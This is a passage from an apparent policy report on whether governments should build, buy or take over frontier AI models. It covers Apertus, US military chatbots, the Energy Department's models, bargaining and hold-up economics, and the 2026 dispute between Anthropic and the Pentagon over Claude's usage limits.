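- Cheaper computing. Cities hand out vouchers that pay part of a company's computing bill. Some provinces cut electricity prices for data centers that use Chinese chips, by up to half according to press reports.
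- Researchers, from universities that the state funds.
- Rules. Since August 2023 a company has needed to pass a security review before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and officials have pressed companies to buy Chinese chips.

The last item can slow companies down as well as help them, since Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's for training. It's hard to tell how much the rest mattered. DeepSeek, the company that did most to establish China's reputation in AI, built V3 with little visible state money. But it hired mostly from Chinese universities, and competition among several well-funded companies probably pushed all of them to publish and improve quickly.

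China therefore shows that companies outside the United States can come close to the frontier, but this is little evidence that a government could train a frontier model itself. South Korea's contest follows the Chinese pattern more closely than Apertus does, but Chinese companies, unlike South Korean ones, can earn back their spending in a home market of more than a billion people.

### What the programs achieved short of the frontier

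Language is the area where a smaller model can outperform larger ones. Apertus's training data covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects. Most of those languages have very little data, so the count is a poor measure of quality, but the results are good for Switzerland's own languages. Artificialy often prefers Apertus to other models for clients' translations, especially of sensitive documents. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official papers in-house, and its migration office, which handles personal files in many languages, benefits most.

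Openness has brought Apertus users that its developers did not plan for. One year after release, it had passed four million downloads, though that figure does not show how many people use it. Its community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived versions. AI Singapore built one of its SEA-LION models on Apertus because it wanted to know exactly what data had gone in, which it could not find out for Meta's models. Medical researchers at EPFL built MeditronFO partly on Apertus, and the Basel news site Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. Petersen reports in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* that the non-profit Current AI made a chatbot from Apertus and other open components in seven weeks.

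None of these users needed the best model in the world, and several needed one they could run on their own machines. For an agency with that kind of work, how well a model does in tests on the agency's own documents matters more than how far it trails on a general index.

The programs have also trained people, though this benefit is harder to measure. More than 800 researchers have taken part in the Swiss AI Initiative, though far fewer worked on the training run itself. Korean companies that lost the contest still have engineers who have trained a large model from scratch. Public institutions may struggle to keep such people because labs pay more. In the clearest case, researchers who had learned on China's state-backed Wu Dao project got near the frontier at a company, Zhipu. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the work on Wu Dao, also co-founded Zhipu, whose GLM models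 now rank among the best open-weight models.

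## Why does the United States government buy its models?

The US government is better placed than any other to pay for a frontier model. The Pentagon's research and development budget is several times what Anthropic spends on research computing, and the Energy Department owns several of the world's fastest supercomputers. But no federal agency has trained a model close to the best. Agencies have mostly built their own software around models that companies had trained, and lately they have bought the software too.

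### The military's own chatbots

In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified military work. Commercial chatbots had not yet passed the Pentagon's security checks, and leaders worried that troops would paste sensitive material into them anyway. In the laboratory's announcement, its chief information officer, Alexis Bonnell, called NIPRGPT a "critical bridge" until the commercial tools were ready. More than 80,000 people tried it in three months, and about 700,000 across the Pentagon had used it by the end of 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

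The Air Force did not train the models behind NIPRGPT. An Air Force spokesperson described the platform as a set of commercial tools that companies had integrated with the laboratory, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The models reportedly included versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

The Army's chatbot, CamoGPT, worked in much the same way. It had 75,000 users by August 2025, and three soldiers and five contractors built and ran it. One of them, the data engineer Aidan Doyle, told *Army Intelligence* that his team "does not train LLMs" and instead hosted open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral (Comanse 2025). He hoped to develop an Army-specific model that would better handle the service's acronyms and doctrine.

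In April 2025 the Army blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT from its networks, citing cybersecurity and data concerns. AI companies complained that the Air Force was spending money to duplicate what they already sold.

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a single platform for commercial models. Three weeks later the Air Force closed its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, which it had planned to keep running into 2026. Users had to move their files themselves, without a tool for exporting their data. Users of a government's own system can therefore lose it as abruptly as a vendor's customers can.

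The Army kept CamoGPT, but as a research tool for testing newer uses of AI. For everyday work, the Army offers a separate workspace with more than 23 models from companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026).

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon built GenAI.mil for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The launch was hasty, and some staff first learned of the platform from a pop-up on their computers that read "I want YOU to use AI" (Fortune, 2026). Still, it had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of its intended users, though the figure does not show how often they use it.

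Google's Gemini was the only model on the Pentagon's generative AI portal when it launched. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, joined on August 31, 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that all three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but dropped it in the dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The same dispute led the Pentagon to order Claude off classified networks.

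Officials say they want several vendors so that no single one can lock them in. But adding vendors has been slow. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT in February 2026 and took nearly seven months to make it available.

The Pentagon is also moving older government software onto GenAI.mil. In June 2026 its digital and AI office, the CDAO (2026), announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, its own tool for searching military policy, to the platform.

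### What the national laboratories have trained

The Energy Department's laboratories have come closer to building a language model than the military has. Argonne National Laboratory started AuroraGPT to train models on scientific papers and data with its Aurora supercomputer. Early press coverage, such as TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*, described a model with a trillion weights. Argonne's project description, *AuroraGPT*, describes a planned series of models ranging from 8 billion weights to 400 billion or more.

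The models that the team has presented are much smaller. Slides on the training runs, *AuroraGPT*, show one with 7 billion weights that read 2 trillion tokens, and one with 2 billion weights that read 7 trillion. By the rule of thumb used for Apertus, each run took about the same computing:

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8 × 10^22 operations

That is roughly one-seventieth of what Apertus used and less than a thousandth of 10^26. The team trained the larger model on 64 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes (the linked computers that make up the machine), which is under 1 percent of the hardware.

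The laboratory paid for AuroraGPT from its internal research fund, partly to learn how to do this kind of work. The team developed faster ways to extract text from scientific papers and remove duplicates, which other projects can use. But Argonne's scientists have stronger models to choose from. According to *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), the laboratory's own service offered about 30 models in September 2025, four of which were versions of AuroraGPT. Most of the others came from companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and the largest had 405 billion weights.

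The Energy Department proposed a more ambitious program in 2024, FASST, which included frontier-scale computing. A Senate bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for the program, but Congress did not pass it. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who has worked in both government computing and the AI industry, argued on his blog that the department had to find a place in an industry that was moving ahead without it (Lockwood, 2024).

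### The Genesis Mission

The department's current program, the Genesis Mission, aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

The department announced $320 million in funding in December 2025 and $293 million in March 2026, together less than Anthropic spends on computing in six days. Lockwood believes this was mostly relabeled research money, and notes that some of the programs predate Genesis. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

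The department has also spread the money widely, ending the first year with 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Under the March call for proposals, the smaller grants were less than $1 million over six to nine months, and the larger ones were about $5 million over several years. These sums suit research projects but are far too small for a frontier training run.

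Hardware is a smaller obstacle. Genesis includes two planned machines with about 10,000 chips each and a larger one at Argonne, Solstice, which Nvidia has said will have 100,000. At the speed assumed earlier for newer chips, Solstice could perform almost 8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, several times as many as it took to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But a single team would need the whole machine for those three months, which the department has not proposed.

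The US government has instead chosen Arcee, a small American developer of open-weight models, to train the first Genesis language model. In July 2026 the two announced Genesis-Science-1, which will have around a trillion weights and should be able to repair old scientific code, run simulations and keep a record that other researchers can check. Arcee also supplies the computing. Government scientists provide data and realistic tasks and judge the results, according to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). Anyone will be able to download the weights.

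Neither partner has disclosed how much computing the model will take. Nvidia says Arcee's previous large model, with 400 billion weights, used 2,048 Nvidia chips. Under the same assumptions, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, more than twice what Apertus took and about a sixth of 10^26. The Decoder reports that Arcee cut short the later training of its 400-billion-weight model because it ran out of time on the cluster.

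Arcee planned to release Genesis-Science-1 before the end of 2026, and no release had made the news by early December.

The Department of Energy's reasons for wanting the model resemble Switzerland's. Its *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that a laboratory may need to run a model on its own machines, keep one version unchanged for years and avoid permanent dependence on a company's service.

| Effort | Who trained the model | Size | Status |
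|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT (Air Force) | Companies | Not disclosed | Closed at the end of 2025 |
| CamoGPT (Army) | Companies, including Meta, Google and Mistral | Varies | Kept as a research tool |
| AuroraGPT (Argonne) | The laboratory | 2 billion and 7 billion weights | Research models |
| Genesis-Science-1 (Energy Department) | Arcee | About a trillion weights | Release planned for late 2026 |
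| GenAI.mil (Pentagon) | Google, OpenAI and xAI | Not disclosed | Almost 1.7 million users in July 2026 |

### Why agencies buy

A 1994 federal law tells agencies to check the market first and, as far as practicable, to buy a commercial product if one meets their needs. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, overstated this rule in Nextgov's *AI.gov* when he wrote that agencies must buy commercial products instead of developing their own. He was attacking a plan by the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, for a chatbot that would connect to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Chaillan founded a company that sells a competing product.

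Courts have enforced the rule. In 2016 Palantir won a lawsuit against the Army, which had planned to pay for a new intelligence system without properly checking whether a commercial one would do. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018. An official who wanted to pay a contractor for a custom chatbot would have to show why ChatGPT or Gemini was not good enough. The law applies only to purchases, so it does not stop a national laboratory from training a model with its own staff.

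Price is another reason. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. These introductory prices were meant to win customers and may not last, but that year they were far below the cost of even a modest training run.

Buying is also usually faster. Google already had a finished model when the Pentagon wanted one for three million people, and the company can supply the next version when it is ready. The delay with ChatGPT shows that the Pentagon's own approvals can use up some of the time saved.

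Hiring may be the hardest problem to solve with money, because federal pay limits are only part of it. Lockwood argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that skilled people will keep leaving the government until it also offers a compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. In *government's role in AI*, he advises agencies to plan for constant turnover.

The national laboratories have meanwhile moved toward work that companies are less likely to do. They hold decades of scientific data and can produce more by simulating physical systems such as nuclear reactors, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points out. Under the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, they train specialized models for fields such as materials and chemistry, but the software agents that plan the research run on American companies' frontier models.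 The department's *Genesis Mission Models Team* calls cooperation with industry a core tenet.

In February 2025, before the mission began, about 1,500 researchers at nine laboratories had already spent a day testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. The event was held partly to help the companies improve their models, so the government was giving them the kind of expert feedback that a public model would have needed.

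This division of labor is reasonable for science, but it leaves the government dependent on companies for general-purpose models. Several people have proposed ways to change that.

### A public model

Sitaraman and Pascal made the fullest American proposal for government-built AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published in September 2024 by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy center. They want the government to own data centers, train models on them and hire many AI specialists. The public system would exist alongside private ones, which the government would regulate somewhat like public utilities.

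Supporters of a public model argue that the government needs an option that no private owner can withdraw. They also expect that in-house experts would help the government judge vendors' offers better, and that vendors would charge less if they knew the government could do the work itself. The Navy's aircraft factory worked this way, but a public model well behind the frontier would be a weaker check on prices.

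New York Times columnist Ezra Klein revived the idea in 2026 by calling for a government-developed "public option". Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in the Washington Examiner (*The government has no business in AI*, 2026) that such a model would be obsolete before it was finished. He argued that the government would have to bid against the richest companies in history for engineers and chips, that members of Congress would fight over where to put the data centers, and that whoever held power could influence which sources the model trusted.

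Both sides cite the disastrous 2013 launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website. Nighohossian blames the government, while Sitaraman and Pascal blame its reliance on contractors. The government had hired contractors to build the site and managed them badly, so the case suggests that an agency needs its own experts even when it buys. It is weak evidence about whether an agency could train a frontier model itself.

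Lockwood says it is absurd to expect "affordable" AI experts to work for the mission when the leading labs pay so much. He also thinks Sitaraman and Pascal overlook partnerships that already work. Contractors run the Energy Department's laboratories and have bought supercomputers from industry for decades, and anyone can use and improve much of the software for training AI.

He is less convincing on the risk from suppliers. In 2024 he asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product over a political or policy difference with the government. The dispute with Anthropic is now a partial example, although it was the Pentagon that ordered the company's products removed.

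### A contractor-run AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists has a smaller proposal, a National AI Laboratory under the Commerce Department. It would be a federally funded research and development center run by an outside organization, like NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. Such a center can hire outside the civil service pay scale.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests starting the laboratory with a few dozen staff and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Its example for the full-size laboratory is a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. The laboratory would mainly test models for weaknesses that attackers could exploit and help write standards. It might train small models for experiments, but the proposal avoids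 the cost of building large ones.

This laboratory would have a better chance of finding staff than a public frontier lab. Many top researchers at companies have been seeking university posts, despite much lower pay, to get more freedom in their research, and the laboratory could offer the same freedom. But it would not replace a commercial model for the government, because its full budget would pay for little more than one day of Anthropic's computing.

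Setting up such a center would also take time, as recent ones needed about 18 months, longer than many models stay on the market. The federation acknowledges other problems with existing centers, including missions that grow beyond their original purpose and complaints that the Energy Department micromanages its laboratories.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that such a project would have a budget of roughly $240 billion a year if the government spent the same share of national income on it as it did on the Apollo program at its peak. That could pay for a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, around 10,000 times as many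 as GPT-4 took.

That budget is about six times Anthropic's current annual computing spending, and 2 × 10^29 operations are 2,000 times the level that most of its 2026 models stayed under. The estimate shows that the United States could outspend any single lab if Congress funded AI as it once funded the Moon landing, but it is not a forecast that Congress will. The project would also need chips, power and engineers that companies have already committed to their own plans, so it would probably have to absorb the labs or at least take over some of their orders.

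Critics also worry about how other countries would respond. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China might sabotage an open American race for dominance before it succeeded. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington treats frontier AI only as something to deny to China, Beijing will see every link between an American lab and the government as containment.

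### Public ownership of the labs

The government could acquire part of a lab instead of building one. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. Senior Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a portion of profits, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarizes press reports.

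The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, rejects both outright ownership and smaller stakes. Its analyst Adam Thierer argues that officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, a choice he says is better left to competition. If the aim is to share the wealth or reduce the risks, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every company.

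His objection is strongest against a state that uses its shares to direct the labs, but a government can own shares without doing so. When the US government took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Even half the shares might not give the government control of an AI lab, because a trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board. Sanders's plan could give the public a large share of the profits and still leave the labs' managers in charge of their models.

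### What a takeover would need

The president has no clear legal power to seize an AI lab in peacetime. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and decide where scarce materials go. The act also once let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

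jhallard points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the government has mostly used the Defense Production Act to redirect physical goods, from aluminum and titanium in its early years to medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. An older law still allows the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a mandatory defense order, but Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and a court might not treat a file of model weights as a plant.

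Congress could pass a new law to take ownership of an AI lab. The Constitution would then require the government to pay the owners fair compensation, which for a leading lab could cost more than several years of training. The government would also have to decide what to do with the lab's contracts, including its huge commitments to buy future computing. Some of the customers whose payments keep the lab running, especially foreign governments and companies, might leave if the US government owned it.

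The staff would be the hardest part to keep. The government can legally take chips, buildings and weights, but it cannot force engineers to stay. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. A takeover could make leaving easier, since employees who own shares would receive part of the compensation. Some might stay for the mission or for access to an enormous supply of chips, but others would join a rival or start a new company.

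## How does having an alternative change who sets the terms?

A government that neither builds a frontier model nor takes over a lab has to bargain with existing labs. What each side can get depends partly on what it can fall back on if negotiations fail. A ministry might use a rival lab's model or one of its own, while a lab can usually rely on its other customers. Economists call this fallback an outside option and have worked out when it changes a deal.

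### What a fallback changes

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyzes two sides who take turns proposing how to split a gain that is worth less to them with each round of delay. Both sides are rational and know each other's preferences. If they are equally patient and can reply quickly, they split the gain almost evenly. If one side is more patient, it gets more. A side that has just refused an offer may also leave and take its fallback.

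In this game, a fallback improves a side's deal only if it is worth more than what that side would get by staying. Suppose the two sides are dividing a gain of 100, and each round of delay shrinks it by a tenth. The side that makes the first offer gets about 53 and the other gets about 47. If the second side has a fallback worth 30, the split stays the same, because it would get less by leaving. If its fallback is worth 60, it gets 60, which is just enough to keep it from leaving.

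That result applies when only the wish to avoid delay pushes the two sides to agree. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare this with talks that might collapse for good. In such talks even a poor fallback counts, because its owner could end up with it. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100, and a collapse would leave one with nothing and the other with 30. They share the remaining 70 equally, so the second side gets 65. A mediocre public model may therefore help a government little in a routine contract renewal, but more in a public dispute that could end in a ban.

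How much each side loses from delay can matter more than its size. If each side loses a fixed amount with every round of bargaining, and the amounts differ, the side that loses less gets nearly everything. An army that needs a model during a war is in a weak position against a lab that earns little from the army and can wait.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government uses supplier A's model, which comes with restrictions on use. The numbers in this example are invented, and each is an option's value to the government minus its price.

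The government values A's model, with its restrictions, at 90. Rival B sells an unrestricted model worth 95. The government's own model, perhaps an open-weight model that its staff have adapted, is worth 60. Switching from A would take 15 off the value of either alternative through money spent, time and lost function, leaving B's model worth 80 and the government's own worth 45. The government therefore stays with A and accepts its terms, though it would choose B if it were choosing for the first time.

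| Situation | A's model | B's model after switching | Own model after switching | What the government does | How much value A's restrictions could still remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching costs 15 | 90 | 80 | 45 | Stays with A | 10 |
| Switching to B costs 3 | 90 | 92 | 45 | Moves to B | None; A would have to improve its offer by 2 |
| Every lab holds the same line | 90 | No freer than A's | 45 | Stays with A | 45 |
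| Every lab holds the same line, and the own model is worth 80 | 90 | No freer than A's | 65 | Stays with A | 25 |

A rival vendor makes it harder for one lab to impose its terms. While B's unrestricted model is available at 80, improving the government's own model from 60 to 80 changes nothing, because the government's model would be worth only 65 after switching. The same improvement matters a great deal when the labs act together, because the government's own model is then the only way to escape their restrictions.

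Labs may find it hard to act together, since the first one to drop a restriction could win the government's business. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) recounts how the Pentagon soon had a new contract with OpenAI after falling out with Anthropic in 2026. Labs are more likely to keep the same restrictions if a law requires it or their employees all insist on it. A foreign government could also cut off all its labs' exports at once. If a government puts the chance of any of these events at one in ten, a model worth 45 adds at most 4.5 points on average compared with having nothing. Whether that justifies the expense depends on how badly the government would cope without any model.

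A fallback also has to be ready. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on what export controls on frontier AI mean for countries without frontier labs, describes an export directive that took effect in days. No government can buy a replacement that fast. In the example, the government's own model is worth 45 only if it already runs on government machines and staff have tested it on their own work.

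### How a buyer becomes locked in

Before a government signs a contract, it isn't tied to any lab, and several may want the business. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes how this changes as the buyer and the supplier invest in equipment, skills and routines that would be worth less with anyone else. Competition among many bidders becomes a relationship between a few parties, and remains one when the contract comes up for renewal.

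For an agency that uses an AI model, these investments include software written around the model, security approvals, and staff who have learned where it makes mistakes. They also explain how the government in the example could have come to use A. Suppose A's original terms made its model worth 97, slightly more than B's. Once the government has adapted to A, A can tighten its terms until the model is worth just over 80 without losing the government as a customer, a problem economists call hold-up.

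Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates hold-up with a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their owners sign a long-term contract but cannot list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later the plant's owner wants coal with less ash, which costs more to produce. The contract lets the mine supply the worse coal, and bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for the better kind. A plant owner who expects this might build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport, or buy the mine.

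Ownership matters because it confers what Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call residual rights of control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher's contract with a printer covers one print run and the book sells unexpectedly well, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. Similarly, a lab that hosts its own model has the right to decide on uses that nobody foresaw.

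Safety terms leave many such gaps. The Strange Loop Canon newsletter essay *Aligning Anthropic* points out that an exception for missile defense would leave a dozen other scenarios to argue over, and that people define mass surveillance differently.

Ownership has drawbacks too. A mine manager who becomes the power plant's employee needs permission to try a new idea and may not keep the gains, so she has less reason to look for one. The plant's owner could promise to interfere only when it helps, but Williamson explains that nobody should rely on that promise because the owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself. A government that took over a lab and promised to leave its researchers alone would have the same trouble convincing them.

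Buying the mine also helps only if someone other than its current manager can run it. Hart notes that an irreplaceable manager can demand a huge raise after the sale. A lab's researchers are in the same position, so a government that bought a lab could still face hold-up over the next model.

A cheaper remedy is to avoid depending on one supplier. Williamson observes that a buyer can redesign a product so that it needs fewer specialized investments, usually with some loss of performance. An agency could keep its data, tests and software separate from any particular model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends this for armed forces, because a vendor's policy, update or withdrawal can limit what commanders can do. Contracts can give an agency the right to return to an older version, but that right does not make it possible to substitute another company's model.

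Making systems portable helps a government only if another supplier exists. In *Fault Lines* (2026), officials at British local councils say that only a few specialist companies serve them and that vendors are slow to respond when councils ask for features. A council with fully portable systems could therefore still have no other supplier to move them to.

The theory has a gap that its founders acknowledge. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that fully rational parties could avoid the problem without changing who owns what. Under their contract, one side states its costs, the other may challenge the statement, and whoever is wrong pays a large fine. Hart replies that he knows of no one who uses such a contract and concludes that people are not fully rational. He also concedes that economists have no widely accepted theory of incomplete contracts. Williamson's broader account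 has better evidence. By 2006 researchers had tested it more than 800 times, and he reports that most of the tests supported it.

### What happens when one side feels cheated

Hart and his colleagues also tested how people respond to terms they resent. In their experiment, two students playing sellers competed for each buyer's contract. The buyer could fix a price at the start or keep the right to choose one later within a range. Keeping that right should have been more profitable, because the seller's costs were uncertain and a fixed price sometimes made trade impossible.

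Many buyers chose a fixed price anyway, and they earned more from it. When buyers chose the price later, sellers often accepted it but then paid a small amount to cause the buyer a larger loss. Sellers seldom did this when competition had set the price, even if that price left them with almost no profit.

If labs behave similarly, a government does better to settle safety terms while several of them are still competing for the contract. A lab that gives in later might do what the contract requires but be slow to provide fixes and advice. The experiment suggests that whoever wins a dispute over terms may get less cooperation from the other side afterward, though students playing for small sums are weak evidence about companies.

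### When the government makes the threat

Now suppose the government wants A to let officials test each model before release, and threatens to suspend A's model if A refuses. The government is trying to use safety leverage, the ability to make another party accept safety terms it would not have chosen. If the government carries out its threat, it also loses the use of the model.

The government loses 10 by suspending A if B's model is available at 80, and 45 if it has only its own model at 45. Binmore and colleagues treat a threat as empty unless the side that made it would want to carry it out after being ignored. Suppose the government puts the harm from leaving A's model in use without tests at 30. The threat to suspend A is then believable if the government can move to B, but not if it has only its own model. If its own model were worth 80 before switching and 65 after, the government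 would lose 25 by suspending A, and the threat would be believable again.

A better fallback makes a threat easier to carry out. The Pentagon's 2026 threat was hard to carry out. According to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, American forces relied heavily on Anthropic's technology in the Iran operation, which began a day after the ultimatum.

The calculation changes if the suspension covers the whole country, because companies and citizens would lose the model too. If their loss were 40, the total loss would be 65 even with the improved public model, above the harm of 30 that the government wants to prevent.

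### When a contract cannot describe quality

A government also has to choose between paying an outsider and doing the work itself. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) study this choice for services whose quality a contract cannot fully describe. Their main example is a prison, where a contract can specify meals and medical care but not how well guards handle a fight.

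The manager of the service can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) in money but lowers quality by b(e), or effort i into improving quality, which brings a benefit of β(i) after subtracting extra costs. A prime (′) marks the gain or loss from one more unit of effort, and each unit of effort costs the manager 1.

| Who decides | Cuts costs until | Improves quality until |
|---|---|---|
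| Someone acting for society as a whole | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| A private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| A public employee | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

The contractor cuts costs too much because it keeps all the savings and ignores the lost quality. It improves quality too little because it has to negotiate payment for each improvement and gets only half the benefit. The public employee does too little of both because she needs permission for either change and gets at most half the gain. She gets less if the government can easily replace her. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how replaceable she is. In this model, private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower.

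Hart and colleagues conclude that a government should contract out when cost cutting does little damage, or when a contract or competition can limit the damage, and especially when innovation matters. It should keep the work in-house when cost cutting does serious damage and innovation would bring little gain. They would contract out weapons production, because a contract can require a weapon to meet performance tests. They would keep the armed forces and foreign policy in government hands. Foreign policy often changes, and a contractor could charge for every change.

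A frontier model is like a weapon in that innovation matters and tests can measure much of its performance. But no contract can specify how it should behave in every situation, much as a prison contract cannot specify every use of force. The theory therefore supports buying the model while keeping the tests and decisions about its use inside government.

This advice rests on assumptions that only partly fit AI. In the prison model, the government is the contractor's only possible customer. An AI lab has millions of other customers and would lose some of them if it cut quality in ways they noticed. It would have less reason to maintain quality that only one agency can see, such as accuracy on classified work.

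Hart and colleagues also assume at first that the government wants what society wants. When they drop that assumption, they show that corrupt politicians tend to contract out too much, because they can sell contracts for bribes, while politicians who reward supporters with public jobs keep too much work in-house. A lab and a ministry may also disagree about safety. The lab may see a limit on surveillance as part of its model's quality, while the ministry sees it as a defect. Whichever side owns the model then gets its way, whether or not it is right.

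### Buying power, legal power and technical knowledge

Governments have at least three kinds of power over a lab, and they may have one without the others.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the American government now uses its buying power, the ability to offer or withhold money, to choose which vendors help build its AI systems and on what terms. The strength of that power depends on how much a lab would lose without the government's money. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, about 1 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

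Legal power can bind a lab that would rather give up the sale, and it can cover models the government never buys. It is weaker against companies abroad, and courts can limit it. It also leaves the problem of incomplete contracts, since Hart and colleagues point out that any regulation can be treated as one. If a law requires adequate testing, someone still has to decide what is adequate, and the lab knows its model better than the regulator does.

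Technical knowledge helps officials judge whether a supplier is keeping its promises, but they also need information and the will to act on it. The American immigration service once hired ESMOR to run a detention center in New Jersey and had its own officials on site. ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them, and the agency did less than it could have to enforce the contract.

The Swiss researchers who built Apertus know how to train and test a large model, but their government buys too little to sway an American lab. The European Union can fine labs that sell in its market, but it has no public team that has trained a frontier model. A British council has little technical knowledge, buying power or legal authority. Each of these also works poorly alone, since a buyer without technical knowledge pays for promises it cannot check, and a lab can ignore an expert who has no buying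 power or legal authority.

### What the example leaves out

The invented example describes a single deal, so reputation plays no part in it. A government might suspend a model at a loss to convince other labs that it will carry out its threats. A lab might turn down a profitable contract so that later customers take its limits seriously. Grossman and Hart also leave reputation out of their theory, arguing that repeated dealings help two firms whether or not they merge. That is reasonable for a theory of mergers, but in a dispute over safety terms, reputation can make a threat believable when it otherwise would not be.

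The example also treats each side as a single person. A lab's employees may protest or resign over a contract, as Google's did over Project Maven, and officials may not anticipate this. Staff who use a model every day may value it at 90, while a minister publicly quarreling with the lab values it at much less. Politics also affects which terms a lab can ask for. Lawfare argues that the language OpenAI disclosed from its 2026 Pentagon agreement matters less than the conditions in which the two negotiated it, with Pentagon leaders insisting on "any lawful use".

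Secrecy is a harder problem for the theory. A lab cannot see what an agency does with its model on a classified network, so it may never learn that the agency broke a restriction. The Pentagon had said publicly that it did not intend to cross either of Anthropic's two lines. According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, the dispute was over whether a contract would hold it to that commitment. A binding clause is worth less to a lab that cannot detect a breach, although it would still give the agency's own lawyers and inspectors something to enforce. Officials also do not know how good a lab's unreleased models are. In the basic bargaining game, two rational sides who know how much the other values a deal agree on the first offer. Hidden information is one reason real negotiations drag on or collapse.

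## Can a lab hold a government to its safety terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use Claude. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". One federal court has since ruled that label unlawful, while another has upheld a similar label issued under a different law. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other labs' models.

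### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

By July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had a head start in classified work. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 Anthropic made Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security users, available to them through its partners' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

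Anthropic's two limits applied throughout this period. They were part of a usage policy that the platform companies had accepted, so Anthropic had no direct contact with the soldiers and analysts using Claude. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

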